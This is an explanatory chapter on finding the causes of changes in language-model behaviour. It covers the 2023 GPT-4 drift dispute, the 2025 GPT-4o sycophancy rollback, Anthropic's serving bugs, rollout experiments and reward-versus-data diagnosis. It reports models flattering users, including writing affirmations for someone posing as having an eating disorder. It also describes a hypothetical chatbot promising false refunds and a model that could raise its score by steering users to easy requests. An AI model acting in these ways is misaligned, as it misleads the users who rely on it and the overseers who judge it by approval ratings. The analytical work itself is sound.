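When a new prompt and new weights cause a failure together, testing only one of the changes is misleading, as it is with two prompt lines that are both necessary. Restoring the old prompt cuts the failure rate from 20% to 4%, and restoring the old weights cuts it to 3%, so either change can look like the sole cause. In an ACH matrix, the prompt test is strong evidence against "weights alone" and the weights test is strong evidence against "prompt alone", so a matrix without a column for the combination would rule out both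 hypotheses.

The four cells need large samples. With 30 replies in each, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, so a result of 15 could easily be mostly chance. With 500 in each, it is about 2 points. The formula also assumes that effects add, when they might multiply. In this example, the new prompt multiplies the old rate by 1.5 and the new weights multiply it by 2, so if the effects multiply, the two changes together would give 6%, still far below 20%. But rates of 2%, 4%, 4% and 8% would show a 2-point interaction by the formula and none if effects multiply, so reporting all four rates is safer.

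### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Researchers have argued over this kind of comparison since at least July 2023. Many users then believed that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had been getting worse, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots. The June version of GPT-4 was far worse at deciding whether a number was prime, and news outlets asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

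The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not support that conclusion. All 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so testing only primes had made the March version look far more capable. The coding test had a similar flaw. The June version tended to add text around its code, and the test counted a reply as a failure if it would not run exactly as written, even if the code itself was correct.

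More broadly, they argued that a model's capability differs from its behaviour. Makers rarely repeat pretraining, the main source of capabilities, because it is so expensive. They fine-tune more often, which can change how the model responds to a given prompt while leaving its abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues revised the study that October, using 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is right roughly half the time on an even mix. The March version's 84% can be reconciled with the claim that it was only guessing, because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor such as 2 or 5 that the March version could spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor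 below 30, which leaves only about 5% of the composites in that range.

The revised study also contains a real two-by-two comparison of versions and prompts. The figures are GPT-4's accuracy on the prime question:

| | Asked for yes or no | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The interaction is 51.1 − 51.0 − 84.0 + 59.6, or about −24 points, so most of the 33-point fall appears only when the prompt asks for reasoning. The June version had stopped following that instruction, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The same happened when the task was to count the "happy numbers" in a range, where a habit of saying yes or no could not help because the answer is a number. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and asking for steps raised accuracy by 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June.

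These results fit changed behaviour better than lost ability. A more direct test would be to look for a prompt that gets the June version to write out its steps again. If its accuracy recovered, that would show it had kept the ability. Whether the model had lost the ability or only changed its behaviour mattered little to a company whose product had just stopped working. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (Scientific American), Zou himself said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

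### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, OpenAI had to explain a change in behaviour that nobody disputed. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

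OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy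 worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI had checked the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, though the next section explains how such results can mislead. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

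The flattery began with the update and eased once OpenAI withdrew it, which is strong evidence that the update was responsible. But the rollback reversed all the changes together, so the result would have been the same whether the thumbs reward alone caused the flattery, fresher data alone did, or the changes had an effect only in combination. The rollback therefore has no diagnosticity for choosing among these explanations. OpenAI wrote cautiously in an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part".

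OpenAI normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. That is weak evidence that they didn't cause the sycophancy, since the tests didn't measure it. Properly identifying the cause would require training versions with every combination of the changes. Three changes make eight versions, as with xAI's three suspect lines, but each version needs its own training run instead of a few minutes of editing. Investigators can also use training records, as OpenAI later did to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, a case covered in a later section.

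MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a change in ChatGPT's system prompt that might also have caused the behaviour. OpenAI's account of its training makes the prompt change unlikely to be the whole cause. But OpenAI edited the prompt only a day before restoring the old weights, so an outsider watching ChatGPT could not separate the effects of the two changes. OpenAI could have tested all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts, but its posts give no failure rates for any of them.

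### Keeping track of versions

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to describe their known limitations. Investigators still have to keep their own records, partly because there are so many releases to track. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a 2026 review, lists eight general models from five makers released in September 2026.

A model's name may not identify its weights. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of coding errors, recorded the model name that each maker's system returned during its tests that April. The names for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 included a date, but those for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. DeepSeek's was an alias, a label that a maker can move to a different model. With only an alias, an investigator cannot be sure that two tests a month apart used the same weights.

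Old snapshots also disappear. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months. When Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, returned in October 2026 to models first tested between July and September, three had already been retired. A company that wants to compare versions later therefore has to save replies now, along with the model's exact name, the date, the settings and the prompt. This need not cost much, since Parikh's test of how readily a model agrees with its user costs about a dollar per model.

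Regular testing of this kind can show when versions have not improved steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini, from oldest to newest, average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. An investigator who compared only the last two would have seen progress, but the newest generation was about as sycophantic as the oldest.

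### Comparing models from different makers

If one maker's model has a failure and other makers' models given the same prompts do not, the likely cause is something that maker chose, such as its fine-tuning examples or rewards. If every maker's model has the failure, the cause is more likely something they share, such as text from the web or the practice of rewarding replies that people like.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on statements describing harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. GPT-4o judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned. The researchers also had human answers to the advice requests, mostly popular replies on Reddit. The table shows six of the models. Its first two percentage columns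 leave out replies that took no clear side. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, includes them.

| Who replied | Approved, advice | Approved, harmful actions | Approved, harmful actions, share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 9% |
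| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 22% | 4% |
| People | 39% | – | – |

On advice, all 11 models approved at least 77% of the time, about twice the human rate, which suggests a shared cause. On harmful actions, the rates ranged from 22% to 71%, which suggests that the makers' own choices caused the differences. The last column weakens part of this second conclusion, because GPT-5 and Qwen each approved of about 4% of the harmful actions. GPT-5 looks much more sycophantic than Qwen mostly because it rarely disapproved, having avoided taking a side in 92% of its replies.

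The GPT-4o snapshot in this study dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, yet it approved of users in 91% of the advice replies that took a side. Comparing snapshots could explain why ChatGPT became more flattering in April 2025, but the tendency to flatter was older, and other makers' models had it too.

A shared failure can also come from the test. Popular Reddit replies may be harsher than most people's advice, and any bias in the judge would affect all 11 models. But the judge agreed well with two human markers on replies that took a clear side, and the gap between models and people is at least 38 points, so the test is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

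Parikh's study helps to separate shared text from shared training methods as explanations for a habit found across models. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm choices such as a cat's name. In 103 of them, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?", by 27 points on average. Four open projects publish their models at successive stages of training, so Parikh could see when this pattern began. In all four, it was absent after pretraining and present at the end of training, with gaps of 10 to 28 points. The later stages of training are therefore a much better explanation for this one habit than web text. The result does not show whether example replies or rewards caused it, because the later stages include both. Commercial makers may also use different training methods.

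Differences between makers are hard to interpret. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral's models, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the maker alone cannot explain the gap between those two. The paper also found that more capable models were less sycophantic, which may be part of the reason. Qwen had the second-highest rate here, but it was the least approving of harmful actions in Cheng and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions and model versions, and an investigator who had read only one of them could easily blame the wrong maker.

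A system prompt can also change how models from different makers rank. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had eight recent models talk with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. The share of conversations in which a model gave way ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A system prompt that put accuracy first lowered the rate for every model. Gemini's fell to 7.4%, and Kimi K3 then had the highest rate, 22.3%. This is the two-by-two design with makers in place of versions, and it shows a large interaction. The prompt also made Gemini's replies cold or dismissive more often, in 41.8% of the conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%.

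For the same reason, an investigator should access every model in the same way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) warns that results depend on how the researcher accesses the model. If an investigator compares one maker's app with another maker's bare model, any difference could come from the app's system prompt and harness as well as from the models' weights.

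### Why makers are not independent witnesses

Suppose an investigator thinks a model is three times as likely to flatter users if the cause is shared web text as if it is the maker's own choices. Eight flattering models from eight makers would then favour web text by 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1, if the makers worked independently. But if seven of them had trained their models on the eighth's replies, the eight models would provide little more evidence than one. Copying would also explain the shared failure even if web text played no part.

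Makers do train on the output of models. OpenAI's May 2025 post describes fine-tuning on ideal replies from "humans or existing models", though it does not specify whose models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The figure was 97% for two Llama models from Meta, one probably built on the other. The researchers knew of no public link between the Google and Writer models. The match does not prove copying, since the two might share an ancestor or a supplier of training data, but the same error in both should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

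Errors overlap less among models from the largest makers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that shared web text and similar training on human feedback may be responsible. Some correlation would occur anyway, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

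Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question is bad. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two makers all failed the same 6 of 46 questions, and its possible reasons include faulty questions, shared training biases and misconceptions. The sample is too small to show which of these reasons apply. Investigators should check the questions by hand before treating a failure shared by models from many makers as evidence about their training. It also helps to include models like the four open ones that Parikh tested, because versions from different stages of their training are published and show when the failure first appeared.

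## Rollouts, test groups and affected users as natural experiments

To compare two snapshots, an investigator needs to be able to run both. If the old one is no longer available, or the suspected cause is a change to the servers, the company's release process may provide a comparison instead. Companies rarely give a change to everyone at once, so for a time only some users have it.

In a staged rollout, engineers send a change to perhaps 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it, checking for problems at each step. They call the small group that gets it first a canary. In an A/B test, software assigns users at random to the old or new version, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. A holdout is a small random group that stays on the old version for weeks or months after everyone else has moved. Sometimes a change reaches only some users or requests without anyone having planned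 a test, as when a fault hits only some servers. Researchers call a comparison of the affected and unaffected groups a natural experiment.

If a shop's chatbot falsely promises refunds only to customers on the new server software, a system prompt that every customer shares cannot be the whole explanation. Such evidence is strongest when customers are assigned to the software at random. A staged rollout may begin with the company's staff or with one country, and those people may ask different questions from everyone else.

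### Comparing the change in each group

Suppose the shop updates the server software for half its customers. Among those customers, false promises rise from 2% of conversations to 9%. Among the rest, they rise from 2% to 3%. A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the update for 7 points, but the customers who never received it also fared slightly worse, perhaps because a holiday sale brought harder questions. The difference-in-differences method subtracts that background change:

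Effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The difference in differences is (9 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 6 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations for each of the four rates, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the update. Nobody can observe this, but an investigator can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier weeks. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) made this check for an AI tool that reached different countries at different times. It used Australia as the comparison for the United States, Great Britain and Canada because Australian petitions had followed similar trends before the tool arrived.

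Similar trends are harder to define when the groups start at different levels. If the exposed customers had started at 4%, the background change might have added one percentage point, taking them to 5%, or multiplied their rate by 1.5, taking them to 6%. The estimated effect would depend on which of these we assumed.

In June 2026, a US export control directive created an unusually clean natural experiment by cutting off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The Fable 5 users had chosen the model, but the directive determined when they lost it. The outcome was the share of the developers' pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within a week.

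Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before Fable's release with the ban. Nobody had the model in either period, so the result should have been close to zero, but it was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. Chance could explain that difference, but it is larger in size than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the share may not have changed in quite the same way in both groups.

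The use of merge rate as the outcome is a bigger weakness. The Fable users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged before Fable's release, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. A worse model might not have lowered it much either, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, 95% were merged by the person who opened them.

Difference-in-differences also measures the combined effect of all the changes that reached the exposed group together. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an accidental example. The researchers were putting the same questions to five chatbots twice a day when Mistral, a French AI company, moved their account to a new interface as part of a phased rollout. The Mistral chatbot's comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length in a single step, though the researchers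 had not changed their prompts. A second account still on the old interface would have helped to show whether the move was responsible, but not whether it had brought new weights, a new system prompt or new settings.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic blamed three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

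Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Where | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Mostly Anthropic's own service | Generally worse replies |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Anthropic's own service only | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
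| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic's own service only | The same |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back from 4 September | Anthropic's own service only | Poor word choices |

Anthropic's system at first misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, sending ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, increased the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

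A faulty setting on the TPU servers corrupted the output by occasionally giving a high probability to words that should rarely appear.

In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, because parts of the program worked at different numerical precision and identified different words as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which returned wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran nearby and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and then work, so an engineer who replayed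 a customer's bad conversation might have found nothing wrong.

### Separating the servers from the weights and the prompt

Three contrasts could have pointed an investigator towards the servers:

| Contrast | Weights | Prompt | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on different platforms | Similar failure rates | Similar rates if the prompts are the same | Rates can differ widely |
| Different models on the same date | Needs a change to each model | Needs text that all the customers share | Expected if the models share servers |
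| Same model before and after a server change | No change | No change | Failure starts or stops |

Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall but only 0.18% on Bedrock. Anthropic could count misrouted requests only once it knew about the fault. To compare the platforms in August, an investigator would have had to send the same prompts to each one and grade the replies.

Comparisons across models and dates are most informative for the corrupted output. Three models with different weights began to produce stray characters on the same day. Anthropic then reversed the change for the Opus models on 28 August and for Sonnet 4 on 2 September, so for five days one group had recovered and the other had not. A prompt or a change in the weights would not easily produce that pattern. Willison (2025) adds that Anthropic had previously said it does not change a released model's weights without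 changing its version number, which, if true, makes an unannounced change to the weights less likely.

None of this rules out deliberate throttling, which would also be a deployment explanation. Throttling to save capacity should be heaviest when demand is highest, but the worst hour of misrouting fell on a Sunday, when demand is presumably lower. This is only weak evidence against throttling, because the figure comes from Anthropic.

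The overlap between the bugs hid these patterns. Google's chips could not explain all the problems, because Bedrock customers also had misrouted requests. A fault in Sonnet 4 could not explain the Opus complaints, and nothing released on 25 August could explain complaints from earlier in the month. In an ACH matrix that listed only single causes, every hypothesis would have had evidence against it. Sorting the reports by symptom before filling in the matrix would have helped, because the Thai characters had one start date and one affected service, whereas "Claude seems worse" could have come from any of the bugs or from none.

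Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. On 30 August, as Willison recorded, it reported a 56.5-hour degradation of Opus 4.1 and blamed an update to its serving software. By 9 September it had found two bugs affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models. It never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which a later section examines in full, also attributes complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three separate causes.

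### How many replies it takes to notice a rare fault

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and a release to a canary group. They missed these faults, partly because the faults were rare. If a share p of requests fails and requests are independent, the chance of meeting at least one failure in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the misrouting fault, assuming that every misrouted request produced a visibly bad reply:

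| Share misrouted | When or where | Requests for a 95% chance of one bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Worst hour | 18 |
| 0.8% | From 5 August | 373 |
| 0.18% | Peak on Bedrock | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% | Upper limit on Vertex AI | About 750,000 |

These numbers suit a symptom like a Thai word in an English reply, which a healthy model almost never produces. A weaker answer is much harder to detect, because healthy models give weak answers too. Suppose 5% of replies are bad anyway. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of them failed, the total would rise only to about 5.8%. An investigator would need about 14,000 replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% were misrouted, about 70 replies in each group would be enough. The real fault was probably harder to detect than this, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovered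 from isolated mistakes.

Requests were not independent either. Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go to the same server. If they always did, an engineer who sent all 373 test requests in one conversation would have a 0.8% chance of meeting the fault, rather than the 95% chance expected from independent requests. Ten conversations of 37 requests each would raise the chance to about 8%. An investigator should therefore open many separate conversations and count conversations rather than messages.

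Sticky routing also explains why users disagreed. One developer might have received several bad responses in an afternoon while a colleague using the same model saw nothing unusual. The 30% figure for Claude Code includes everyone with at least one misrouted message, whether they had one or a hundred, and Anthropic did not publish the distribution. If routing had been independent at a steady 0.8%, anyone sending 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted.

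OpenAI tried to catch rare faults by recording more about each failure. When users complained that autumn about Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI let them attach a conversation to a report and traced it to the exact hardware that had served it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team modelled the share of users who kept using the product hour by hour against hardware type, server cluster, software version, time of day and subscription plan. The results gave some support to a suspicion about older hardware. This would have been weak evidence on its own, since people can leave for many reasons. But the team also tested each type of hardware, found slight problems with the older machines and removed them.

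In the same investigation, OpenAI tested two months of prompt changes and found no sign that they had made Codex worse. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even at 0.25%, an investigator would need about 1,200 independent sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI found no single large cause and thought smaller faults had combined with changes in how people used Codex.

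### What complaints can measure

A failure becomes a complaint only if the user notices it and reports it, and groups of users differ in how often they do each. Suppose a fault spoils 1,000 replies on each of two platforms. If one user in 20 reports it on the platform with a convenient feedback button and one in 200 on the other, the company receives 50 complaints from the first and 5 from the second. An analyst who counts complaints will see a tenfold difference between platforms that fail equally often. This problem affects Claude, since developers could report faults directly from Claude Code, while a shopper using a chatbot built on Bedrock would probably complain to the shop.

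Complaints also affect which conversations engineers can read. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users but leaves engineers with a selected sample, because a customer who believes a false promise of a refund, for example, has no reason to report it.

Changes in who gives feedback can look like a change in the model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often Claude risked distorting people's beliefs or taking over their personal decisions. In conversations that users had submitted as feedback, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the increase to the new models, because different people may have begun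 sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. They had no unexposed group that would have let them distinguish between these explanations.

Complaints still help find faults. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the 2025 bugs, and it reversed the compiler change for Opus 3 after users reported problems. But to estimate a failure rate, a company should grade a random sample of replies from each group. If it has only complaints, it can check whether reports about billing rose by the same factor as reports about quality. If they did, people may simply be complaining more.

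### Groups that choose themselves, overlap or mix

Hua's study also shows that a comparison is much weaker when people choose their own group. Besides the ban, it covered 1,208 developers who switched models at five Claude upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). But before switching, they opened 23.5% of their pull requests as outsiders to the project, compared with 11.7% for developers who didn't switch. After switching, the share of their pull requests in their own projects rose from 64.3% to 74.5%. The people, the tasks and the model all differed, so Hua treats the result as an association. The same caution applies to the people who picked ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, discussed in the next section.

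To study the ban, Hua compared developers by whether they had access to Fable 5, not by whether they used it for a particular task. A comparison by use would have made Fable 5 look worse if developers saved it for their hardest work. Using access instead dilutes the measured effect, because when access returned, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5.

Even with random assignment, other experiments running at the same time can affect an experiment's result. The shop's invented failure rates from the previous section were 2% with the old prompt and old weights, 3% with only the new prompt, 4% with only the new weights, and 20% with both. If one team tests the prompt and another tests the weights on the same customers, each giving its change to a random half, the prompt team will compare average failure rates of 11.5% and 3% and report that the new prompt adds 8.5 points. That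 figure doesn't apply to any customer, because the prompt adds 1 point with the old weights and 16 with the new ones.

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes how LinkedIn handles overlapping experiments by grouping users according to which experiments they entered and comparing users within each group. The method can fail if one experiment changes who enters another. In one case, 96% of the people who kept the old version in a notification test never entered a second notification test, compared with 79% of those who got the new version. Hosseini cites evidence that most interactions between experiments are small, so a company need not check every pair, but a new prompt and a new model in the same chatbot are an obvious pair to check.

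Spillover happens when one group's treatment affects the other. If customers on the faulty server software tell their friends that the shop's bot gives refunds, the friends will start asking for them, and the bot may give in more often on the unexposed servers too. If this raises the unexposed group's failure rate from 2% to 5%, when it would otherwise have risen to 3%, the difference-in-differences estimate falls from 6 points to 4, although the software is just as faulty. Groups can also affect each other by competing for the same servers. Assigning whole regions to one version reduces spillover through word of mouth, but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

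### When users prefer the failure

An A/B test can have random groups and still favor a faulty version. This appears to have happened when OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update and users seemed to like the flattering version. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the model that gave them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's judgement received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. If a company measures approval or return visits, this kind of failure will look like an improvement.

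Conversely, *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how a better model can lose an A/B test because it encourages people to ask for more. In Li's invented example, 100 users of each model ask for a routine email. Both models write a usable one 90% of the time, but the new model's emails are usually excellent and the old model's are usually bland. People who receive an excellent email then ask for something difficult, people who receive a bland one ask for another routine email, and the rest leave.

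| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies to routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable replies to difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Routine requests in the second round | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second round | 10 | 80 |
| Usable replies in the second round | 83% | 72% |
| Average of both rounds | 87% | 81% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of task, yet its overall score is 6 points lower. An investigator who saw only the totals might look for a fault in its weights. Replaying the same saved requests through both models would rank them correctly here, and reporting results separately for each kind of task would show why the live test ranked them differently. Li points out that a model could also raise its score by steering people towards easy requests.

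Companies often discard the first days of an A/B test because people react to novelty, but Li notes that this gives more weight to the later period, when the two groups' requests may have drifted furthest apart. Stopping a test early can also miss harm that develops slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for weeks and found that sycophantic AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but their satisfaction with real-world social interactions fell. Most still chose it when given the option. A holdout that lasts for months could detect such an effect if the company also asks users about life outside the chatbot.

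## Telling reward causes from training-data causes

Rollouts and holdouts can show that a failure began with a new snapshot. But comparing users can't show whether the model learned the behavior from training examples or from rewards, since everyone on that snapshot gets the same weights. Prompt edits and version comparisons usually can't either, because both causes act through the weights.

The fix depends on whether the training data or the reward caused the failure. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds because its fine-tuning examples did, the developer can delete those examples. If it does so because generous replies scored well in reinforcement learning, deleting the examples leaves the incentive in place, and the next model may learn the habit again.

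The two causes also feed each other. Reinforcement learning makes some replies more common, but only replies that the model already writes occasionally, so earlier training supplies the raw material. Makers also train new models on replies from older ones, so a reply that earned a high reward in one round can become an example in the next. A simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting behaviour, shows how quickly this can build up:

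Odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ ÷ β)

Here Δ is the extra score a reply earns for containing some phrase, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Suppose the shop's bot writes "no questions asked" in 0.1% of replies, and Δ ÷ β is 3. Since e³ is about 20, one round of training raises the rate to about 2%. If the maker fine-tunes the next model on the resulting replies and then trains it with the same reward, the rate reaches about 29%.

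Suppose the maker drops the reward before the second round. The new model still starts at 2%, twenty times the original rate. An investigator who searches its training examples will find the phrase often and conclude that the examples caused the model to use it. That is correct for this model, but the phrase became common in the examples because of a reward in an earlier training run.

### Four tests

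Four tests can help to separate the causes. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the maker saves during training.

| Test | Points to reward if | Points to data if | Can mislead because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores of paired replies | Replies with the habit outscore replies to the same task without it | Scores are about equal | The replies may differ in other ways |
| Track the habit across checkpoints | It grows during reinforcement learning | It is already there when reinforcement learning begins | Rewards can bring out a habit that examples planted |
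| Search the training set | Examples of the habit are rare | Examples are common, or contain a matching error | The examples may be copies of rewarded replies |
| Retrain without the suspect part | The habit goes when the reward goes | The habit goes when the examples go | A small trial run may not behave like the full one |

The first three need only records that the developer may already have, but the fourth needs new training runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as part of Anthropic's normal procedure. If the company suspects that one reinforcement-learning environment (a set of tasks with its own scoring) is the cause, it trains with and without that environment.

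Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests on a commercial model, which is one reason the overuse of words such as "delve" remains unexplained. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, comparisons between models suggest that training on human preferences contributed, but an exploratory study with human participants did not establish the mechanism.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used three of the four tests. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT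 had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that something in the release was responsible, but OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

Mentions rose more sharply with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's "personalities", settings that change its style through the system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful mentor who finds the world strange and enjoys it. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of replies gives the relative rates:

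- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- All other replies: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 = about 78

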